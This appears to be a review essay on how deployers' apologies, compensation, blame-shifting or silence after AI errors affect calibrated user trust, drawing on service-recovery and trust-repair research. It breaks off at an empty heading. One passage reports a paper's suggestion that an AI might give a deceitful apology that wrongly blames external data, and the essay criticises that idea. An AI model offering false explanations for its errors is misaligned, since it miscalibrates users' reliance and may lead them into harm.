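# How deployers' responses to AI errors shape lasting user trust

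## Service recovery, blame and calibrated trust

Companies and public bodies now use AI systems to serve people who act on the output, and some of that output is wrong. A chatbot misquotes a refund rule, or a coding tool deletes files. The deployer, meaning the organisation that offers the system to users whether or not it built the underlying model, can respond by apologising, explaining, paying compensation, blaming somebody else, fixing the fault or saying nothing. Research on how these responses affect users' trust in AI is young, but the same choices have been studied for longer in human service. Marketing scholars have studied complaints since the early 1980s, psychologists have run experiments on how people regain each other's trust, and engineers have asked how far an operator should trust a machine. These three literatures provide terms for describing the AI cases and a benchmark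 to compare them with.

### Fairness after a failure

A service failure occurs when a service falls short of what the organisation led the customer to expect. Service recovery is what the organisation then does to put things right. Suppose a shop promises to deliver a birthday present on Friday, but it arrives on Monday, after the birthday. The shop might refund the postage. It might let the customer complain through a two-minute form or send them round several departments. The person who answers might listen and explain what happened, or recite a script.

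Researchers group the customer's reactions under perceived justice, meaning how fair the customer finds the recovery. Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome, here whether the refund makes up for the spoiled birthday. Procedural justice is the fairness of the process, which customers tend to see as fair when complaining is quick and easy and gives them some say in the result. Interactional justice is the fairness of the personal treatment, including whether anyone gave an honest and polite explanation.

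Each kind of justice is linked most closely to a different part of the company's response. *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011) pooled 87 studies with 28,826 participants. Compensation correlated .53 with distributive justice, considerate staff behaviour .59 with interactional justice, and smooth complaint procedures .51 with procedural justice. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one; reviewers in this field usually treat anything up to .10 as small and .40 or more as large.) Each part of the response can also be linked to other kinds of justice. Compensation, for example, correlated .45 with interactional justice, perhaps because customers take a refund as a friendly act.

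Gelbrich and Roschk counted an apology as psychological compensation, arguing that a failure makes the customer lose some face and an apology restores a little of it. Their compensation figures therefore combine refunds, replacements and apologies, and do not isolate the effect of an apology offered without money. None of their three categories covers removing the cause of the failure, which is often the most important response for software.

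Compensation is more strongly linked to customers' satisfaction than to their loyalty. It correlated .35 with satisfaction with how the firm handled the problem and .37 with overall satisfaction, but only .20 with loyalty, the stated intention to keep dealing with the firm. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation associated with compensation, about 12% for satisfaction with the handling and 4% for loyalty.

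When Gelbrich and Roschk fitted all the links together in one statistical model, only one of the three kinds of justice, the fairness of the outcome, reliably affected satisfaction with how the complaint was handled, with a standardised weight of .54. For overall satisfaction, which predicted loyalty better, personal treatment had a weight of .41 and the outcome .31. The gap between those two weights is too small to rank them, but the result undercuts the common assumption that compensation matters most. Personal treatment also mattered more when the failure had cost the customer no money, as with many wrong answers from a chatbot.

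There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these numbers to AI. First, studies in this literature almost always measure loyalty by what people say they will do, whereas a later field experiment on Uber's late rides measured what customers spent. Second, Gelbrich and Roschk left trust out of their model because few studies had measured it, and those few differed on where it belonged in the causal chain.

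### Who or what the customer blames

How customers respond to a service recovery depends partly on what they think caused the failure. This judgment, called attribution, has three dimensions. Locus is whether the cause lies with the seller, the buyer, or something outside both. Stability is whether the cause will last. Controllability is whether somebody could have prevented it.

In *Attributional Thoughts about Consumer Behavior* (2000), the psychologist Bernard Weiner argued that two of these dimensions affect customers differently. Customers' beliefs about stability shape whether they expect to be satisfied next time, while their beliefs about controllability shape whom they hold responsible and whether they want to retaliate.

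The late parcel's three-day delay could have had different causes, and the cause affects how the customer responds. If a snowstorm shut the motorway, the cause is outside the shop, temporary and beyond anyone's control, so the customer grumbles about the weather and orders again. If a warehouse worker put the parcel on the wrong van, the cause is internal and preventable, so the customer will probably want an apology or the postage back. But such a slip need not recur, and a second order is still quite likely. If the shop takes more orders every December than its vans can carry, the cause is again internal and preventable, and it will still be there next December. An apology might soothe the customer's anger, but it gives no reason to expect the next parcel on time.

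Folkes (1984), in *Consumer Reactions to Product Failure*, applied attribution theory to disappointed buyers. According to the summary of that line of work in *Service Recovery Paradox* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007), people who thought the cause of a failure would persist were less willing to come back, and people who held the firm responsible were more likely to expect an apology or a refund. In an experiment with 366 consumers, *Effects of product failure severity and locus of causality* (2016), participants rated a brand lowest when it had caused the product failure, higher when a natural disaster had, and highest when the consumer had.

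An external attribution, which places the cause outside the system or the firm, works only if customers believe it, even though that ranking can make it look less damaging to a firm than an internal one. It also doesn't address stability, meaning whether the cause is likely to persist. When a deployer blames its model supplier, the same model still answers the next user. A deployer that accepts the blame and offers a credible fix gives the user a reason to expect better.

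### The service recovery paradox

Some writers on service argue that a well-handled failure leaves customers more satisfied than no failure would have, a claim known as the service recovery paradox. The usual explanation is that after a failure, customers form a new and often low expectation of how the firm will recover. A firm that greatly exceeds this expectation can raise satisfaction above where it was before the failure, while a firm that falls short of it fails the customer a second time.

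De Matos and colleagues searched 333 papers and dissertations, found 21 studies that had tested the service recovery paradox, and pooled them after dropping one very large outlier. Each comparison was between customers who had received a strong recovery and either customers who had experienced no failure or the same customers before the failure. A positive correlation supports the paradox.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Pooled correlation |
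|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 18 | 7,502 | .125 |
| Intention to buy again | 12 | 7,788 | −.072 |
| Word of mouth | 6 | 672 | −.080 |
| Corporate image | 2 | 762 | −.084 |

Only the figure for satisfaction differs from zero at the usual 5% level. It is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and comes largely from hotels. The four hotel samples averaged .495, the five restaurant samples .044, and the nine other samples −.057. De Matos and colleagues suggest that guests in the middle of a trip cannot easily leave, so they stay long enough to seek and receive a recovery. The effect also appeared larger among students than among other customers, though that difference was less certain.

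The failure on repurchase should be interpreted cautiously because the underlying studies were small. A new study would need about 748 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of −.072, and few of these studies came close. The true effect could well be zero or slightly negative. A sizeable benefit looks unlikely, since the upper end of the confidence interval is roughly zero.

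De Matos and colleagues offer one explanation for why people would be happier but no keener to return. Customers may think about the recovery, such as a free night or a helpful manager, when they rate their satisfaction, but remember that the firm did not deliver the first time when they decide whether to buy again. That decision involves predicting whether the firm will be reliable, which is closer to what trust in an AI system involves.

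The paradox also seems to need favourable conditions. In role-play experiments with business undergraduates, Magnini, Ford, Markowski and Honeycutt (2007) found it most likely when the failure seemed mild, the customer had no earlier failure with the firm, the cause looked temporary, and the firm had little control over it. The last two conditions are attributions of stability and control. The condition of no earlier failure is hard to meet with AI, since anyone who uses an assistant every day will encounter more than one error. The meta-analysis could not pool results on trust because only one study had measured it.

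### Apology, denial and two kinds of broken trust

Trust repair is any act meant to raise trust again after it has been damaged. Experiments on it come from a different research tradition than the complaint studies and mostly concern individuals. They rely on a distinction that the complaint studies lack, between competence violations, which are breaches of trust that people attribute to a lack of ability, and integrity violations, which people attribute to dishonesty or broken principles.

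Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior tax accountant job. The recruiter says the applicant's last employer reported that she had filed a return understating a client's capital gains. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax code well enough, and half that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either took responsibility, apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed it on office politics.

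Apology generally did better than denial when she was accused of ignorance, but denial did better when she was accused of deliberate misfiling. The pattern was strongest in ratings of her integrity and weaker in the students' willingness to hire her and give her responsibilities. It did not appear in ratings of her competence or in a general measure of willingness to take a risk on her.

The proposed explanation is that people judge competence and honesty differently from a single act. They assume that capable people sometimes perform badly but incapable people cannot perform brilliantly, so they infer little from one poor performance. They also assume that dishonest people behave honestly when it suits them but honest people do not embezzle, so they take one embezzlement as proof of dishonesty. An apology both confirms guilt and signals reform. After a competence violation, the admission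 does little damage to trust and the promise of reform helps repair it, but after an integrity violation, the admission is ruinous and few people believe the promise.

This advice also depends on whether the accused is later found guilty. In a second experiment, with 444 students, Kim and colleagues added a ruling from a state accountancy board that either found the applicant guilty or cleared her. On all five measures, students trusted her more if she had apologised and was found guilty, or had denied the accusation and was cleared, than if she had given the other response. Even with the ruling, apology still worked better for accusations about competence, and denial for accusations about integrity, on four of the five measures.

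When the charge was deliberate misfiling and the board confirmed it, the applicant who had lied in the interview scored hardly worse on most measures than the one who had admitted it. Kim and colleagues regard this as an irrational reward for lying, and suggest that managers create stronger incentives for honesty. Companies may also benefit from denying guilt. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) compared denial with apology for a company accused of corruption. Denial repaired trust better, even though the evidence against the company was strong. Fuoli and colleagues note that apology has generally been considered the best strategy in crisis communication.

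None of this establishes anything about lasting trust. The students in Kim's study rated a stranger minutes after hearing the accusation and never dealt with her again. Even in that short time, trust was only partly repaired. Ratings after either response were well above the level a pilot group gave right after the accusation, but generally below the level before it.

The distinction between failures of competence and failures of integrity matters for AI because the same event can be seen as either. Kim and colleagues kept the misfiled return constant and changed only the explanation for it. A chatbot's wrong answer will usually look like a failure of competence at first. If users then learn that the deployer knew about the fault or misdescribed it, they also have reason to doubt the deployer's integrity.

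### Trust that matches reliability

When a guilty party successfully denies fault, people trust it more than it deserves. This counts as a success on satisfaction, loyalty and trust ratings, where higher is always better. Engineers who study automation use a different standard.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since a person may trust a tool but be too busy to switch it on, or distrust it but have no alternative. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do, so calibrated trust matches the system's reliability for the task at hand. Too much trust can lead people to follow the system when it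 is wrong (overreliance), and too little can lead them to ignore it when it is right (underreliance).

Lee and See give examples of both too much and too little trust in automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

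Suppose someone has asked an assistant 50 questions, checked every answer, and found 45 of them right. If the questions were similar and the system has not changed, a sensible estimate of its reliability is 90%. If the next answer is wrong, the record becomes 45 out of 51, or about 88%, so a user with calibrated trust should lower their estimate by about two percentage points after this one ordinary error.

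A user whose trust falls to 60% has overreacted, because it would take 25 wrong answers in a row to bring the original record down that far. People seem especially prone to this with machines, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. The user will probably ignore many right answers, which is underreliance. If the deployer then sends a warm apology and a voucher, and the user's trust rises to 98%, the deployer has won back the customer but left them trusting the assistant too much. The assistant would have to get the next 249 questions right to justify that level of trust. A record of 51 answers is thin, and by a standard statistical formula it is compatible with a true reliability of about 77% to 94%. Both 60% and 98% are outside even that wide range.

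How far users should rely on a system that is right 88% of the time depends on the stakes. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) test how language models rely on imperfect partners, and treat calibrated reliance as choosing the action with the lowest expected loss given the evidence. If an uncaught error wastes ten minutes and 12% of answers are wrong, not checking loses the user an average of 1.2 minutes per answer. A thirty-second check that reliably catches errors is therefore worthwhile, but a five-minute one is not. If the error could wipe a database, even a slow check is worthwhile. A user can therefore become more careful after a damaging failure without losing any trust in the ordinary sense, and a study that records only trust or only checking will miss this.

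The two-point rule assumes that the new error came from the same system answering the same kind of question as before. When it didn't, a single error should count for much more. Lee and See's concept of specificity covers both cases. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a system's different functions, and temporal specificity is the degree to which it follows changes in the system's capability over time. If all 50 earlier questions were about opening hours and the wrong answer was about refunds, the user has seen the system answer only one refund question, and it got that one wrong. Its 90% record on opening hours is a very poor guide to how it handles refunds. If the deployer replaced the model the night before, the old record may be a poor guide even to its answers about opening hours.

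An error can also reveal how an assistant fails. When an assistant cites a policy document that does not exist, the user learns that it can invent sources and has reason to doubt every earlier citation that they did not check. A large drop in trust is then reasonable, and a deployer that talks the user out of it makes the user's trust less well calibrated.

This gives explanation a role that the complaint studies do not measure. A repair can make the system more reliable, and trust should rise by about as much as reliability does. Apologies and explanations leave reliability unchanged, but an explanation can show the user whether the fault affects only refunds, when it began, and whether it is still there. A user who knows that only refunds are affected can stop relying on the assistant for those and keep asking it about opening hours.

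## Uber's late rides: apologies and coupons followed for three months

The best evidence on how long an apology's effects last comes from Uber. For *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) ran a 2017 experiment on 1.5 million riders whose trips had arrived late, and tracked their spending for the next 84 days. Three of the four economists who ran it worked for Uber at the time, one as chief economist. Their contract let nobody review the manuscript before its release.

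A late Uber ride is similar to an AI error. Uber's software shows an estimated arrival time before the rider books, the rider decides partly based on that estimate, and sometimes it is wrong. However, heavy traffic or a driver's wrong turn can make a ride late even when the estimate was sound. Riders also know right away when they are late, whereas someone who gets the wrong refund rule from a chatbot may not find out for weeks.

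Before the experiment, Halperin and colleagues compared riders who had arrived very late with similar riders who took the same kind of trip and arrived on time. The late riders spent 5–10% less with Uber afterwards. That estimate comes from matched customer records rather than a randomised trial, and the full analysis is available only on request. If it is right, riders reacted strongly to one bad trip. Riders in the experiment had taken about 131 trips on average, and roughly one trip in twenty met the experiment's definition of late, so a typical long-standing customer had probably already had several such delays.

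### Why an apology has to cost something

The experiment tested a model from Ho's *Apologies as Signals* (2012). In the model, a customer cannot directly observe whether a firm is reliable, because a late ride may come from an unreliable firm or from a reliable one on a bad day. The customer revises their opinion of the firm after the ride and again after the firm apologises or keeps quiet, then stays if the firm still looks better than the alternatives. An apology can improve that opinion only if reliable firms apologise more often than unreliable ones.

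Suppose that after a late ride a customer thinks there is a 70% chance that the firm is reliable, and knows that 60% of reliable firms and 30% of unreliable ones apologise in this situation. Out of 100 such firms, 42 of the 70 reliable ones and 9 of the 30 unreliable ones apologise. Reliable firms send 42 of the 51 apologies, so a customer who receives one should raise the estimate to about 82%. Of the 49 firms that don't apologise, 28 are reliable, so a customer who hears nothing should lower the estimate to about 57%. If both kinds of firm apologise equally often, the customer learns nothing from an apology and the estimate stays at 70%.

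An apology can signal that a firm is reliable only if unreliable firms have a reason not to send one. Suppose an apology makes a customer ten percentage points more likely to stay. A reliable firm that expects to earn $80 from a customer who stays gains $8 on average by apologising. An unreliable firm might expect only $30, because the customer will soon find out it is unreliable and leave, so it gains $3. Including a $5 coupon is therefore worthwhile only for the reliable firm. An email alone is nearly free, so both firms gain from sending it and customers have no reason to take notice.

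A firm can risk or give up something other than money when it apologizes. A firm that promises to do better invites the customer to judge it more harshly next time, which is a bigger risk for a firm that is often late. A firm that admits to being bad at something gives up part of its reputation. In the model, apologies matter most early on, while the customer is still unsure. A customer who starts at 0.95 instead of 0.70 would move only to about 0.97 after the same apology.

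### Four messages, with and without a coupon

Halperin and colleagues set a lateness threshold for each city in six of Uber's largest American markets to catch the most delayed 5% of trips on UberX, the standard service. That usually meant arriving 10 to 15 minutes after the estimate. Uber emailed these riders an hour after the trip ended, except those in the control group.

Uber sent some riders a basic apology, which expressed regret that the trip had taken longer than estimated. Other riders received an apology in which Uber took the blame for underestimating the journey, or one that promised, "we're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on". The rest received no apology. Half of the riders in each condition also got a $5 coupon for a future trip, which made eight groups, including a control group that received neither an apology nor a coupon.

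The main outcome was spending net of coupons, so an $8 trip with a $5 coupon counted as $3. A coupon therefore counted as a gain only if it raised spending by more than its value.

### Small gains, and only with a coupon

In the first week the differences were tiny. Riders in the control group spent $45.42 on average, those who got only a coupon $45.74, those who got only an apology $45.75, and those who got both $45.65. On these raw averages, an apology alone did as well as a coupon alone. But the groups differed slightly from the start because Uber's systems could not spread newly registered users evenly across them. Halperin and colleagues therefore adjusted for each rider's history with Uber and for the city, date and hour of the late trip. The adjusted estimates below are approximate percentage changes from the control group. One dagger marks significance at the 10% level and a double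 dagger at the 5% level, according to the key printed with the results.

| Email after the late trip | 7 days | 14 days | 28 days | 56 days | 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon only | +1.5‡ | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Basic apology | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5‡ | +1.2† | +1.5‡ | +1.1† | +0.9 |
| Admission of fault | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
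| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3† | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.1† | +1.1† |
| Promise | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.6† | −1.4 |
| Promise and coupon | +0.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

A coupon without a promise raised net spending by about 1.5% in the first week and about 1% after three months, recovering roughly a tenth to a third of the estimated 5–10% loss from a late trip. The coupon was still profitable for Uber, and its small effect fits the weak link between compensation and loyalty in Gelbrich and Roschk's meta-analysis.

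The effects of apologies without a coupon started near zero and drifted down. None of the three was clearly negative on its own at day 84, but when Halperin and colleagues pooled them, the combined effect was significantly below zero. The decline between day 7 and day 84 was also statistically significant (p < 0.001), while apologies with a coupon showed no reliable decline (p = 0.18).

Most of the individual estimates are fragile. By the printed key, only three of the 35 reach the 5% level and six more reach the 10% level, though the standard errors suggest that several of those six are nearer to 5%. Chance alone would produce three or four at the 10% level. Ho (2017), in *Apologizing on Demand*, registered the trial the day before it began and publicly named future demand as the outcome, but set no date for measuring it. The pattern across the rows is therefore better evidence than any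 one cell. The number of trips shows a similar pattern a little more clearly. After 84 days, riders given a coupon without a promise had taken 0.7–1.0% more trips than the control group, and riders given a promise without a coupon had taken 1.1% fewer.

Apologies that included a promise did worst, with or without a coupon. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Halperin and colleagues wrote that by day 84 riders who got a promise, even with a coupon, had spent less than they would have without an apology. That claim is too strong for riders who got both, because the estimated effect is −0.6% with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

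The promise was probably hard to keep, because Uber had raised expectations without improving its estimates. Riders in the control group took about 2.8 trips in the first week, or about 34 trips over twelve weeks at that pace. If one trip in twenty is as late as the one that prompted the email, and late trips occur independently, a rider taking 34 trips has more than an 80% chance of another late one before the follow-up ends.

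All these effects are averages over everyone Uber emailed, and recipients opened only about 30% of the emails. If the emails affected only the people who opened them, a 1.5% average gain would mean a gain of about 5% among those people. The average effects may be small partly because people pay little attention to company emails.

None of the numbers measures trust. A rider may sensibly conclude that the estimated arrival times are optimistic, start leaving ten minutes earlier, and spend as much as before. That rider's trust would be better calibrated, but the spending data wouldn't show it.

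### A signal or a discount

A coupon makes the next ride cheaper, so it might raise spending without restoring trust. To check this, Halperin and colleagues used another Uber experiment from the same months and cities, in which the company sent $5 promotions at random times. They included only riders with at least one late trip that year. Over the week after they were sent, the randomly timed promotions did 8.3% worse on net spending than the coupons sent after a late trip.

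They take this as a sign that timing matters, and that riders see a coupon after a bad trip as an attempt to make amends. But the coupons differed in more than timing. Riders could use the random promotion several times within one week, and the apology coupon only once in three months. Net spending subtracts the value of every coupon, so heavy use of the random promotion would lower it even if riders took the same trips.

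In *Frustration-Based Promotions*, Cohen, Fiszer and Kim (2021) ran three experiments with Via, a shared-ride company that competes with Uber. After a long wait or a long journey, riders received an apologetic text message, a $5 credit for the next ride, a refund of the fare, or nothing. Only the credit detectably changed how much they used the service afterwards. The third experiment gave riders $5 on the anniversary of joining Via, which seemed to have less effect than the same credit after a bad experience.

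The timing result agrees with Uber's and favours the signalling model. The refund result doesn't, because a refund costs the firm money just as a credit does, so it should also have worked as a signal. Unlike a refund, a credit gives the rider a reason to book another ride, which looks more like an ordinary sales promotion. In another Via experiment, half off the next ride did about as well as the $5 credit, which fits this reading.

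Other predictions of Ho's model had mixed support. It predicts that apologies should matter most to new customers, but Cohen and colleagues found that the credit had a significant effect only among Via's frequent and intermediate riders, and at Uber the results by experience were mixed. The model also predicts that an apology should work worst after a moderate delay, when the firm is most likely to be at fault. A slight delay can happen to anyone, and an extreme one suggests a storm or a road closure. In the Uber data, apologies were indeed least effective after moderate delays, a pattern significant at the 5% level for apologies with a coupon. At Via, however, the credit worked only after long waits, not after long journeys, even though late arrival was the failure studied at Uber. Halperin and colleagues suspect that Via's customers never expected to arrive on time because they know the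 car will stop for others.

If trust is functionally specific, in Lee and See's sense, a rider might respond to Uber's admission that it misjudged an airport run by taking fewer airport trips but still using Uber for everything else. Halperin and colleagues looked for such shifts by comparing airport trips with other trips, rush hour with quieter times, weekends with weekdays, and wet weather with dry. They found no difference in any of the four comparisons, though they say the data lacked the statistical power to settle the question.

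In *The Power of Apology*, a field experiment with dissatisfied customers of a seller on an auction website, Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2010) found that an apology produced much better results for the firm than an offer of cash. The outcome was the customer's public rating of the seller, which is free to change. The seller offered the cash in return for changing the rating, and Halperin and colleagues suggest that the offer may have looked like a bribe. An apology may well be enough to improve a rating without affecting where people spend their money.

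### The second and third apology

Some riders had another late trip within the following weeks. Halperin and colleagues took a subsample of those who had already received the promise, in which Uber said it was working to do better, and sent a random half of them a second apology. Among the riders who received it and then had a third late trip, they apologised again to half.

The first apology with a coupon raised net spending by about 2% in the short run. The second had no significant effect compared with sending no new apology after the second late trip. The third reduced net spending compared with that of riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Riders who received the third apology took fewer trips and spent less even before the coupon was subtracted, so the coupon's cost alone does not explain the drop. Repeated apologies without a coupon made no significant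 difference.

Halperin and colleagues explain this as a broken promise. An apology implies that the failure was unusual, and each further failure makes that harder to believe. Or the third email may just have reminded people how often they had been late. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it measured the effect of repeated apologies for only seven days, so the fall may not have lasted.

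### Customers who had not noticed

Late riders generally know that they are late. The marketing researchers Mason Jenkins, Mary Steffel and Paul Fombelle studied problems that customers may not have noticed, in five experiments published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. The largest covered 3,083 customers of a regional food-delivery company whose orders came up to 15 minutes late. Staff either apologised before the food arrived or did not mention the delay. *When Apology Isn’t the Best Policy* (Jenkins, Fombelle and Steffel, 2019) had already presented the results of this experiment.

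Over the next 90 days, 78.8% of the customers who heard nothing ordered again, against 74.8% of those who received an apology. The customers who heard nothing also placed about two more orders and spent about $54 more. Northeastern University's *The customer might always be right, but apologies actually backfire* puts the total revenue gap at $65,171. Among the 440 customers who answered a survey, those who had received an apology were less satisfied, trusted the company less and were less willing to recommend it, by 0.21 to 0.29 standard deviations. These differences are modest, and only about one customer in seven replied, but unlike the Uber experiment, this study measured stated trust as well as actual purchases.

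Adding a $5 discount to the apology brought no significant improvement, according to MSI's *When Should You Apologize for a Service Failure?* (2022), a summary from a marketing research institute. The same amount did improve results at Uber and Via. The difference could be whether customers had noticed the delay. A coupon may compensate people for a delay they resented, but it cannot make up for drawing attention to one they would have missed.

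In another comparison, customers who got a neutral notice that their delivery time had changed were more satisfied than those who got an apology for the change. According to Northeastern University, Steffel explains that people learn from an apology both that the time has changed and that the change counts as a failure. Apologising did raise satisfaction when customers already knew about a failure or had complained. CMM's *Are Apologies for a Service Failure Always the Best Policy?* (2026), a trade-magazine summary of the experiments, adds that apologies made a firm seem warmer and more honest but less competent.

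For small delays that customers may not notice, Steffel recommends that companies either mention the delay without apologizing or say nothing. This advice conflicts with honest disclosure, especially for AI, because a deployer that reviews its logs will often find errors that users have missed, such as an invented citation or a misquoted refund rule. If the deployer judges its response by satisfaction and repeat business, the delivery study gives it a reason to keep quiet.

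The goal of calibrated trust, however, favors telling users about errors. Both groups of delivery customers had late orders, yet the group that heard nothing trusted the company more. Either those customers trusted it too much or the others trusted it too little, and we can't tell which from a trust rating. Silence about a dinner that is ten minutes late does little harm, because the customer has nothing left to decide once it arrives. But a user who has been given the wrong refund rule may still act on it and lose money. Steffel and Fombelle accept that a firm must warn customers about a hazardous product. In *When Apologizing to Customers Hurts More Than It Helps*, Jenkins, Steffel and Fombelle (2026) also tell managers to weigh legal and ethical factors as well as loyalty.

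The comparison also leaves out customers who discover later that the firm knew. Hardly anyone will look into why a dinner was late, but people do find out about wrong advice, and a competence violation can then become an integrity violation. The neutral notice may avoid this problem if the deployer writes to the people affected, says which answer was wrong and gives the correct one, without expressing regret. That would help users decide how much to rely on the system, and the delivery evidence suggests it would lose the firm less goodwill than an apology.

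## AI advisers and robots that err and apologise

The Uber riders and food-delivery customers were judging a company whose service had gone wrong. In experiments on AI advice, the user sees that a machine's answer is wrong and then decides whether to follow its next one. This research grew out of the finding that people give up on a machine sooner than on a person.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. They paid participants for accurate forecasts, such as predictions of business students' performance from their applications. Participants chose whether to base their bonus on the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a human, who in some of the experiments was the participant. The model was more accurate than the human but still missed often. Participants often chose the model if they had not seen it perform, but much less often if they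 had, even when they had also seen the human do worse.

These people were reacting to having seen an algorithm make a mistake, not rejecting algorithms in general. When asked to compare the two, they thought the human was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people believe this, they would expect a machine to keep making similar errors, while a person might do better next time. In the terms of attribution theory, the machine's error seems to have a stable cause. That could make an apology less convincing, because an apology partly offers the prospect of change. But nobody apologised in these experiments, so they don't show whether an apology would have helped.

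### An adviser that errs and apologises

"Apologizing artificial intelligence", a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, reports two experiments that tested apologies after an adviser's error. According to a summary of the paper in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI, each participant received estimates from either an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first and then made a large, noticeable error. It then did nothing, apologised without explanation, or apologised and gave a cause. One task was objective (estimating a weight) and the other was subjective (scoring attractiveness).

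The stated cause of the error was either internal (the tool did not yet support certain features in the image) or external (the material given to the tool had not included similar images).

The researchers measured confidence in the advice separately from reliance on it. They measured reliance as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the adviser's, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 70 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 75 kg has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5.

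Even with apologies, reliance fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. If the adviser's figure is 10 kg away from the participant's own, the participant moves 4.5 kg less towards the AI's figure than before the error, and 3.4 kg less towards the human's. Confidence showed no significant gap of this kind. More confident people relied more on the advice in both experiments, but measuring confidence alone would not have revealed the larger drop in reliance on the AI.

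A plain apology from the AI did not significantly repair reliance or confidence. OwnYourAI adds that such an apology may do harm, but the results it lists show only that no benefit was detected.

On the objective task, an apology that gave a cause restored more reliance than one that did not, and an external cause worked better than an internal one. The F statistic for that comparison was 55.27, far above what chance would usually produce, but it does not measure the size of the difference. The summary gives neither the number of participants nor the average reliance after each kind of apology. Citing an external cause also helped the AI more than it helped a human expert who gave the same kind of excuse, on both reliance and confidence. On the subjective task, giving a cause made no significant difference. Reliance had fallen less on that task to begin with, perhaps because nobody can be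 certain that an attractiveness score is wrong.

### Why blaming the data might work

The proposed explanation is that users see an AI's competence as fixed. People can imagine a human expert learning what they admit to not knowing, but when an AI's message admits a limit, they expect that limit to remain for the next estimate. The word "yet" in the internal apology suggested future improvement, but this was evidently not enough for it to match the external apology.

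This differs from the result of Kim and colleagues, whose job applicant generally did better by taking the blame when she was accused of incompetence. It is much closer to the research on product failures, which hurt the brand less when they had an outside cause than when the brand was at fault. Users may have been judging the AI as they would an appliance.

The difference in blame may not fully explain the result, because the two messages also differed in how clearly they indicated which pictures cause errors. "The information did not include similar images" suggests that the error came from an unusual picture and that ordinary pictures are safe. "The tool does not support specific features" leaves users guessing which features, and whether the next picture has them. Some of the recovery in trust may therefore have come from users learning, or thinking they had learned, which pictures to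 be wary of. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the AI admit an internal limit and say exactly which pictures it affects.

A more serious objection is that the explanation that best restores reliance may be false. The wording restored reliance, so the same sentence would presumably work just as well when the data had been good and the model was at fault. The paper suggests that a deceitful apology might be permissible in special cases, such as a navigation aid that needs to keep its users calm. That example seems to me a poor one. If the device's apology cites a lost satellite signal when the real problem is an out-of-date map, the driver will trust it again as soon as the signal returns, and may follow it onto a road that no longer exists.

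Even when the external explanation is true, the cause lies outside only the tool. Somebody chose which images to feed it, and that may well have been the deployer. An honest deployer could give the same explanation and still accept responsibility, by saying that it had not trained or tested the system on pictures like this one. The experiments did not test that kind of explanation.

### Studies that favour taking the blame

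Most other research on AI apologies suggests the opposite. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the field, found that studies comparing systems that blame themselves with systems that blame others mostly favour self-blame. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) varied how sincerely an AI agent apologised and whom it blamed, in an online study of 37 people. Participants thought the agents that sincerely accepted blame were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than those that blamed others. The study was small and measured impressions rather than reliance, but the review reports similar preferences in research on robot pharmacy assistants.

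The disagreement comes partly from differences in what counts as an "external" apology. In *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop*, Zhang and colleagues used "Sorry, the question was phrased too ambiguously" as the external apology and "Sorry, I was too timid to ask questions" as the internal one. The internal apology worked best after a failure of logic. But the external one criticises whoever asked the question, and the review found that people respond badly when a system shifts responsibility onto the user. An apology that blames a gap in the data doesn't do this, so it is not surprising that it does better.

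Researchers also disagree about which causes are internal. The *AI & Society* experiments counted missing data as an external cause, while *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of online health consultations, gives the use of inaccurate data as an example of an internal one. For a human adviser, internal causes are those within the person. For an AI, they could be those within the model, the model and its data, or the whole company, so a result for "external attribution" under one definition may be a result for "internal attribution" under another.

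How human the system seems may explain more of the conflict. In Kim and Song (2021), *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, 193 people played a five-round stock-market game with advice from either a human-like or a machine-like AI agent. After its advice failed, the agent blamed either itself or something external. Self-blame restored trust better for the human-like agent, while external blame worked better for the machine-like one. This fits the idea that people judge human-like machines as they would judge people, and other machines as they would judge products. It also makes the *AI & Society* result less of an outlier, since that paper recommends external blame for systems without human features.

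That recommendation may apply to few systems today. Chatbots speak in the first person and hold a conversation, so they seem much more human than a box displaying a weight estimate. For them, Kim and Song's result would favour self-blame, although no participants in these experiments used a current assistant.

Trust repair depends on more than how human-like a robot is. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Bai and Chen tested a robot that departed from a person's directions in a navigation task and then blamed its ability, its integrity or an external factor, or gave no explanation. Of the explanations, blaming an external factor repaired trust best and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it worst. The integrity result matches the human experiments, in which admitting to dishonesty severely damaged trust.

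### What explanations add

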